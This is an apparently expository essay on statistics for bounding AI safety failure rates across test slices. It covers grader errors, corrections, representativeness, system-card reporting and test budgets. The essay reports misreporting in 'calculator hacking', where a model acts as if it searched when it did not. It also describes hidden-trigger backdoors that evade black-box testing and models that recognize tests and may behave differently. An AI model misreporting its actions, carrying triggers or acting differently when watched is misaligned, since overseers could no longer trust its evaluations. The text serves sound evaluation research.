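A grader can flag a harmless output (a false alarm) or pass a harmful one (a miss). Let $f$ be the share of harmless outputs that it flags and $d$ the share of harmful outputs that it flags. If the true failure rate is $p$, the grader flags an average share of

$$r = d\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Suppose it has 1% false alarms and 90% detection:

| True failure rate | Share of outputs flagged | Share of flags that are real failures |
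|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 8% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 48% |
| 2% | 2.8% | 65% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 91% |

This grader makes a failure rate of 0.1% look eleven times as high. A system that never fails would still get about 20 flags in 2,000 tests, half as many as in the running example. Each clean slice of twenty tests would have an 18% chance of at least one flag ($1 - 0.99^{20}$), so about 18 of 100 clean slices would appear to have a problem.

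False alarms make lower bounds too high, and misses make upper bounds too low. After twenty tests without a flag, the 13.9% upper bound applies to the flag rate $r$. Since $r$ is at least $dp$, dividing that bound by the detection rate $d$ gives a valid upper bound on $p$, which is 15.5% at 90% detection. If the grader catches only 40% of harmful answers in Amharic, the same test result gives a bound of 35% for an Amharic slice. In the running example, a person could remove the false alarms by rereading the 40 flagged outputs, but would have to read the other 1,960 to find the misses.

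Misses are common in practice. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, reports a check of 400 verdicts by GPT-4o, which had passed 33 unsafe responses and flagged 15 harmless ones. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a human-rights benchmark, three of the graders had more misses than false alarms in every setup, and the most lopsided one had up to twenty misses for each false alarm.

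### Correcting for grader errors

If the tester knows both error rates, solving the formula for $p$ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which two researchers published in 1978:

$$\hat p = \frac{\hat r - f}{d - f}$$

For the running example as a whole, with 2% of outputs flagged, the corrected failure rate is $(0.02 - 0.01)/0.89$, or 1.1%.

The correction is unstable at low rates because it subtracts two small numbers of similar size, and the tester has to estimate $f$. Suppose people check 200 harmless outputs and find that the grader flagged two. The 95% interval for $f$ runs from 0.1% to 3.6%. The corrected failure rate is 2.1% at the lower end of that interval and negative at the upper end, where the tester would report zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction with a grader whose false alarm rate is 3.2%, and sets the result to zero whenever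 the observed rate is lower than that. The same rule would set the corrected failure rate in the running example to zero.

The correction helps even less in individual slices. The 67 slices with no flags would get a failure rate of −1.1%, and the slice with three flags would rise from 15% to 15.7%. The correction removes the grader's average error but slightly increases the sampling noise.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty about the grader. They simulated a grader that wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects 10% of correct ones, with 1,000 test cases and 200 human-labeled cases to measure its errors. Uncorrected 95% intervals almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the two kinds of error canceled out. The corrected intervals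 contained it about 95% of the time. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. Intervals that wide are still useful for estimating win rates near 50%, but they are nearly useless for failure rates near 2%.

Lee and colleagues also give a formula for when it is better to estimate the rate from the human labels alone. For the grader in the table, the human labels alone are better whenever the true failure rate is below about 1.4%, even if the grader could judge unlimited outputs. When failures are that rare, the uncertainty about the grader's false alarm rate is larger than the sampling error that the extra verdicts remove.

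The safety test in *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) has the same limit. It checks whether a failure rate is below a tolerated level $\alpha$. The cutoff starts at the share of outputs the grader would flag if the failure rate were exactly $\alpha$, which is $f + (d-f)\alpha$, and is then lowered to allow for sampling error and uncertainty about $d$ and $f$. The paper's main example uses a tolerated rate of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 grader verdicts. With the same numbers of labels and verdicts, the grader in the table and a tolerated rate of 2%, these allowances lower the cutoff from 2.8% to about 1.0%. The grader would also flag about 1.0% of the outputs of a system that never fails, so that system would have roughly an even chance of passing. If people graded every output without mistakes, 149 tests with no failures would be enough to show a rate below 2%.

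### Why the worst slice attracts grader errors

Picking the slice with the most flags selects for bad luck, as in the winner's curse, and also for false alarms. Suppose a system never fails, and the grader wrongly flags 1% of its answers on 99 topics. On the hundredth topic, drug side effects, the grader mistakes ordinary medical information for harm 10% of the time. With twenty tests per topic, drug side effects would have the most flags, alone or tied, in 63% of evaluations.

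Fresh tests correct for luck but not for grader error, because the same grader would again flag about 10% of the answers. The tester would then have what looks like good evidence of a problem that exists only in the grader. It is more dangerous for the grader to miss most failures on a slice, because that slice will look like one of the safest and nobody will retest it.

A grader's error rates differ between slices. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well one language model graded another's answers to exam questions. The difference $d - f$, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one, was 0.64 in mathematics and 0.18 in biology. Any error in the estimate of $f$ is divided by this difference, so in biology it grows more than fivefold. For a different model's answers, the same grader's difference was 0.67 in mathematics and 0.53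 in biology. In biology, correcting both models' results with the grader's error rates on one model's answers led to a confident conclusion that the wrong model was better.

Those were factual questions, but safety graders have similar problems. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that graders agreed fairly well on whether a response was a refusal, but much less on whether it was safe. Agreement also varied by language and type of harm.

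The correction from Lee and colleagues stays valid when the failure rate differs between sets of outputs, but only if the grader's error rates stay the same. A tester who doubts that they do would have to measure them separately in every slice. With 200 human labels per slice, a hundred slices would need 20,000 labels, ten times as many as grading the whole test by hand.

### Do the test prompts resemble real use?

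A bound applies only to the kinds of prompts the tester drew from. Suppose twenty tests on forged prescriptions find no failures, but a tenth of real requests on the topic use a fictional framing that none of the test prompts had. If the other requests resemble the test prompts, the failure rate in use could be as high as $0.9 \times 13.9\% + 10\%$, or 22.5%. Even small differences could matter, since Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording can change a request's risk by orders of magnitude.

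OpenAI tries to avoid this problem by testing new models on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with an older model, after removing identifying information.
2. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
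3. Have the new model write the next response.
4. Grade the responses, and use the share with each kind of misbehavior as the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, measure the real rates with the same graders.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) summarizes a study of three releases that used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior and fixed those forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the real rates. The summary reports that the forecasts across all three releases were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

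When the rate of a kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before. But assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor was about as accurate overall, because many of the rates had hardly changed.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues trace most of this error to differences between the simulated and real software environments. With a perfect simulation, changes in what users asked would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5.

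These results don't show that the graders were right. The same graders produced the forecasts and the real rates, so a kind of harm they consistently miss would look rare in both.

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The threshold for discovering a new kind of misbehavior is higher, at about one in 35,000. That estimate is based on an audit of about 700,000 real responses and on the assumption that the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times. Both limits apply to all traffic combined. If one message in 10,000 is in a rare language, a sample of a million messages contains about 100 in that language. Even if none of those shows a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate for that slice is still 3%.

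Outside testers usually don't have recent conversations. When Williams and colleagues used the public WildChat conversations, which date from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. An error of that size still seems small enough to tell common problems from rare ones, at least for chatbots from the same company.

### Does the system behave the same way when tested?

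A system could also pass every test because it fails only under conditions that the tests don't create. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, studies systems that respond exactly like safe ones unless the input contains a hidden trigger, which is rare in tests but common in use.

Suppose a system fails whenever a certain trigger appears in the prompt and never otherwise, and that the trigger appears in one test prompt in 100,000 but in one real prompt in ten. A test with 2,000 random test prompts has a 98% chance of missing the trigger, in which case the results are identical to those of a system that never fails. The true failure rates in real use are 10% and 0%, so any estimate based on these results must be off by at least five percentage points for one of the two systems.

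Srivastava proves a general version. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of test prompts with the trigger, $\delta$ the share of real prompts with it, and $L$ the difference in failure rate that it makes. After $m$ random tests, the average error for at least one of the two systems is at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}\,(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

In the example this comes to 2.5 points, half of what the direct argument gives, so the constant is conservative. The error becomes avoidable only when the test is large enough to include the trigger. By the rule of three, the test needs about $3/\varepsilon$ inputs to have a 95% chance of including it.

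Choosing each prompt in light of earlier results doesn't always help testers. Srivastava considers triggers scattered so randomly that every prompt a tester could pick has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of containing one. The chance of finding a trigger in $m$ attempts is then at most $m\varepsilon$, and the average error is at least $\varepsilon L(1-m\varepsilon)/4$. This is a much weaker result, because triggers scattered that randomly are on average just as rare in real use. To make triggers common in use but practically impossible to find in tests, Srivastava needs cryptography. Someone in the deployment environment uses a secret key to put triggers into the inputs, and no tester without the key can construct one in a reasonable amount of time.

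These theorems are all about worst cases, and Srivastava says they don't imply that ordinary trained models contain such triggers. But they do rule out a guarantee based only on inputs and outputs, unless the tester assumes that there is no trigger or that the tests are likely to include it.

One reply is that testers could look inside the system. Srivastava calculates how many samples are enough if a probe, a detector that reads the model's internal state, can tell when the trigger is active. The Rogan-Gladen correction again adjusts for the detector's errors. With a probe whose detection rate exceeds its false alarm rate by 80 points, estimating the failure rate to within five points with 95% confidence takes about 62,000 samples from real use and as many from tests. This is a weak argument for probes, since grading about 740 outputs from real use would give the same precision.

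A stronger argument is that access to a model's internals lets testers change its behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test. By adjusting its internal activations, they got it to behave during a test as it did with real users. Developers can also control what goes into training, which could keep some triggers from forming. Srivastava leaves open whether any training method can provably prevent triggers.

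Today's models are good at recognizing tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. In the study by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 classified about 99% or more of traditional test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It is less clear whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, but it also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found small effects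 at most in open-weight models. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator has already declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

### Slices that are too coarse

Even with a perfect grader, realistic prompts and a system that behaves consistently, a slice can hide a group of requests that the system handles badly. Suppose 4% of requests about forged prescriptions are in Amharic. The system fails on half of those and on none of the slice's other requests, so the slice's failure rate is 2%, the same as for an ordinary topic. Twenty random tests have a 44% chance of including no Amharic requests. With 20,000 tests, the tester would measure the 2% accurately but would still have to compare languages to notice the problem.

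Srivastava gives a similar example with self-driving cars. If few of the test drives take place in snow, the average is a poor guide to the risk for someone who lives where it snows on nearly every trip.

A bound on the whole slice only loosely limits a hidden group's failure rate. If the slice's failure rate is at most $u$, a group that makes up a share $s$ of the slice fails at most $u/s$ of the time. For the Amharic requests, a slice bound of 2% allows a failure rate of up to 50%. To show that these requests fail less than 10% of the time, the tester would need a bound of 0.4% on the whole slice, which takes about 750 clean tests. If the tester made the Amharic requests a separate slice, 29 clean tests would be enough.

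## How should a small test budget be spent, and what should the report say?

The methods give numbers from 0.8% to 34.4% for the same 40 failures in 2,000 tests. These numbers don't contradict each other, because they describe different slices, and some are limits while others are best guesses.

| Method | Result | What it describes | What it assumes about the slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw worst result | 15% | Observed worst slice, exaggerated on average | Nothing |
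| Largest ordinary upper bound | At most 34.4% | True worst slice | The list was fixed before testing |
| Bonferroni lower bound | At least 0.8% | Observed worst slice | The list was fixed before testing |
| Lower bound on the average | At least 1.5% | True worst slice, without identifying it | The list was fixed before testing |
| Shrinkage, best-fitting prior | 2.3% | Observed worst slice | Failure rates follow one narrow beta distribution |
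| Shrinkage, wider prior | 4.2% | Observed worst slice | Failure rates follow one wider beta distribution |
| Posterior of the maximum, best-fitting prior | Median 3.3%, upper limit 3.9% | True worst slice | Same as for the narrow prior |
| Posterior of the maximum, wider prior | Median 6.8%, upper limit 9.4% | True worst slice | Same as for the wider prior |

The bounds also need independent prompts, and every row needs a reliable grader.

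The gap between 34.4% and 2.3% comes mostly from assuming that the slices are similar, but partly from comparing an upper limit with a best guess. A fair comparison uses the 95% upper limit throughout. For the slice with three failures, that limit is 34.4% from its own twenty tests alone, about 7.5% with the wider prior, and about 3.1% with the best-fitting prior. The best-fitting prior adds the equivalent of 919 tests to every slice. Running that many real tests on all hundred slices would take about 92,000 prompts, so the assumption saves a lot of testing if it's true. These data can't confirm it, because the two priors fit almost equally well.

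### When one slice really is bad

Now suppose the forged-prescriptions slice has eight failures in twenty instead of none, and nothing else changes. The total rises from 40 failures to 48. If every slice failed 2% of the time, only about one evaluation in four million would have eight or more failures in any of its hundred slices.

| Method | Original data | With the bad slice |
|---|---|---|
| Raw worst result | 15% | 40% |
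| Largest ordinary upper bound | 34.4% | 60.6% |
| Bonferroni lower bound, observed worst slice | 0.8% | 10.3% |
| Conditional lower bound, observed worst slice | 0% | 19.6% |
| Lower bound on the average | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Shrinkage, prior refitted to the data | 2.3% | 16% |
| Shrinkage, prior kept from the original data | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Resamples in which the slice stays the sole worst | 20% | 90% |

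Every method that uses each slice's own results now shows a problem with forged prescriptions. Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg all flag the slice as exceeding a 2% tolerance. The conditional bound, which corrects for picking the slice because it looked worst, is close to the ordinary lower bound of 21.7%, because a lead of five failures is unlikely to be luck.

Averaging weakens the signal most, because eight extra failures barely change a rate based on 2,000 tests. Shrinkage weakens it too, as in the earlier example with six failures. A tester who kept the old prior would report 2.8% for a slice that had just failed eight of twenty tests. Refitting the prior raises that estimate to 16%, with a 95% upper limit of only about 25%, and raises the estimate for the slice with three failures from 2.3% to 7.0%.

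Simulations by Berman and colleagues support the same conclusion. They compared corrections for picking the best of several treatments in an experiment. The uncorrected estimate did best when the treatments differed a lot. When the treatments were similar, choosing one on part of the data and measuring its effect on another part did best. They recommend using the uncorrected ranking from all the data to decide which treatment to use. By that logic, a tester with money to repair one slice should repair the one that looks worst, even if the report gives a corrected estimate.

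New models sometimes fail on slices that earlier models handled well. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside assessment of an OpenAI model on biological misuse. Earlier pre-release models had refused requests for help with evading screening, even with the biological classifiers switched off. Under the same conditions, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request on the task. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. A prior based on the earlier models would have lowered the estimated failure rate for the early variant.

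### What the counts leave out

Both tables omit extreme-value forecasts, importance sampling and splitting because these methods need more than pass and failure counts. A forecast needs each prompt's query risk, which can't be estimated from one output per prompt. Importance sampling needs token probabilities from two models, so it is mainly a tool for developers.

Splitting needs a severity score and many new prompts. At 740 evaluations per slice, as in the earlier example, a hundred slices would take 74,000 evaluations, or 37 times the budget. The totals aren't enough to reconstruct an e-process.

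Testers can avoid some of this by recording a severity score from 0 to 100 rather than just pass or fail. Scoring takes little more effort and shows which passes were close calls.

### Fewer slices or broader coverage

With a fixed budget, more slices mean fewer tests in each. The table shows four ways to divide 2,000 tests. The last column gives the median upper bound for a system that fails 2% of the time in every slice.

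| Slices | Tests per slice | Upper bound if no test fails | Typical upper bound at a 2% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 13.9% | 34.4% |
| 20 | 100 | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 400 | 0.7% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.15% | 2.6% |

The last row covers only the average over everything tested. The other rows cover the worst slice, but each defines slices differently. Suppose the tester merges the hundred topics into twenty groups of five, and all 2,000 tests pass. No group fails more than 3.0% of the time, but if all of a group's failures came from one topic, that topic could fail up to 14.8% of the time. That is slightly worse than the 13.9% bound from testing the topics separately, so the tester learns no more about the original topics by merging them.

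Fewer slices make sense when the promise is about broad categories, or when there is good reason to think that the topics in a group fail together. The tester can then work backward from the promised failure rate to the number of slices. Showing that a slice fails less than 3% of the time takes 99 clean tests, so 2,000 tests are enough for twenty slices. A 1% limit takes 299 clean tests per slice, so the same budget is enough for six. Pilditch recommends separate groupings for every factor that evaluators vary and that might affect performance, but acknowledges that finer groupings need more observations and coarser ones can hide differences.

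The limit on the failure rate can differ between slices. For example, ten high-stakes topics could get 99 tests each and the other ninety 11 each (1,980 in total). If the system passes every test, the tester can state with 95% confidence that it fails at most 3.0% of the time on each of the ten topics and at most 23.8% on each of the ninety. This needs no correction for multiple comparisons, for the same reason as in Berger's fabric inspection.

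Broad screening is better when the tester suspects a bad slice but doesn't know where it is. Half of the budget could go to ten tests on each of the hundred topics, and the other half to 40 new tests on each of the 25 topics with the most failures. With Bonferroni's correction for 25 topics, five failures in the 40 new tests are enough to show a failure rate above 2%. If the other 99 topics fail 2% of the time, the chances of confirming the bad one are:

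| True failure rate of the bad topic | Twenty tests on every topic | Ten on every topic, then 40 on the worst 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2% | 13% |
| 20% | 37% | 83% |

The drawback is weaker evidence that a topic has no problem. The 75 topics that were not retested have only ten tests each, and ten tests without a failure leave an upper bound of 25.9% on a topic's failure rate. The evaluator therefore has to decide before testing whether finding a problem or ruling one out matters more.

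### What developers report

AI companies usually release each major model with a system card, a long document on the model's tests and safeguards. Cards from two leading developers in 2026 contain many results by category, but few of those results could support a claim about the worst category.

Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, which makes 112 possible slices. The main table combines them into one figure for each setup. The model gave a harmful response 5.3% of the time (± 0.7 points) when accessed directly, and 0.5% of the time with the instructions the consumer app adds. The table doesn't give the number of prompts.

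The card lists direct-access rates for child safety (0.1%), suicide and self-harm (0.7%) and disordered eating (4.3%). All three are below the overall rate, so the worst of the sixteen areas must be another. Anthropic attributes most of the decline since Claude Opus 5 to illegal substances, but gives no rate for that area alongside the explanation. It describes its grading as deliberately conservative, and many of the flagged responses discouraged drug use but included procedural detail, so a different grader might well have found a different worst area.

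Long conversations produced much higher failure rates and wider margins. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model responded inappropriately 40% of the time (± 14 points) with direct access and 6% (± 7 points) in the app. If these are ordinary 95% margins, each corresponds to about 45 independent conversations. Anthropic warns against comparing the 40% with rates for other risk areas because each area has its own grading rubric. The rates therefore can't be used to identify the worst area.

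Results with no failures are reported without margins of error. In the child safety conversations, the model responded appropriately 100% of the time in the app and 84% (± 6 points) with direct access. The 6-point margin corresponds to about 140 independent conversations. If the app test was the same size, the model's true failure rate in the app could still be as high as 2.1%.

A new test on influence operations uses sixteen scenarios with ten conversations each. Those 160 conversations are equivalent to between 16 and 160 independent tests, depending on how similar conversations from the same scenario are. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1.9% if all the conversations were independent, but 17% if each scenario counted only once.

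OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports safety results by category on conversations chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. The card warns that the error rates don't represent average use. Such tests are good for comparing models and finding weak spots, but a bound computed from them applies only to similarly difficult conversations. The card gives 95% intervals for a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, half of them written by an attacker model that OpenAI had not used in training. In a test with images, it dismisses a decline on hateful content as not statistically significant. But a small test can easily miss a real decline, so this result isn't evidence that the model stayed as safe.

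The card also uses "worst-case" for a test in which an attacker gets $n$ attempts and the model succeeds only if it resists all of them. A model that gave in to 2% of independent attempts would resist a hundred in a row only 13% of the time. This figure measures resistance to a persistent attacker, not performance in the worst category, and a reader could easily confuse the two.

Six days after publication, OpenAI issued a correction adding that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". That is a good warning, and an upper bound would show readers how high the failure rate could still be.

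### What an honest statement contains

A worst-case claim needs enough detail for a reader to recompute the bound and see what it covers:

- The system as tested, including its version, added instructions and active safeguards. In the Claude example, the app's instructions alone changed one failure rate from 40% to 6%.
- What counts as a failure, who or what judged it, and how often that grader misses one.
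- The number of slices, how the evaluator chose them, and whether the list was final before any results came in.
- The number of tests and failures in the worst slice and the size of the smallest slice, with related prompts or repeated outputs counted as such.
- An upper bound with its confidence level, and whether it applies to the average, one slice or the worst slice.
- Any estimate that borrows from other slices, next to the bound that doesn't.
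- What the result doesn't cover, such as other topics, other ways of asking, and behavior that changes when the model recognizes a test.

Marchenko and Somov would also have the report state how often the worst slice stays the worst when the data are resampled, which takes no new tests. In the running example, the 20% figure means readers should not read much into which slice came out worst.

The model's recognition of tests is the hardest item to report well. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card for Anthropic's later Mythos 5.2, which reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, the model's internal state linked recognizing a test to a concrete choice. Cheema objects that the card does little to estimate whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Readers need that estimate to adjust the other results.

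For the running example, the statement could be:

> With 95% confidence, version 3.1 without added instructions fails on at most 34.4% of requests like our test prompts in each of the 100 topics we listed before testing. In the worst topic, it failed on 3 of 20 unrelated prompts. People graded every output. The bound doesn't cover other topics, other ways of asking, or a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

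The evaluator could add that if failure rates vary smoothly between topics, the worst topic's rate is probably between 3% and 7%. If the system had failed eight of the twenty tests on forged prescriptions, the statement should name that topic and give the lower bound on its failure rate, which is 10.3% after correcting for the search through a hundred topics.
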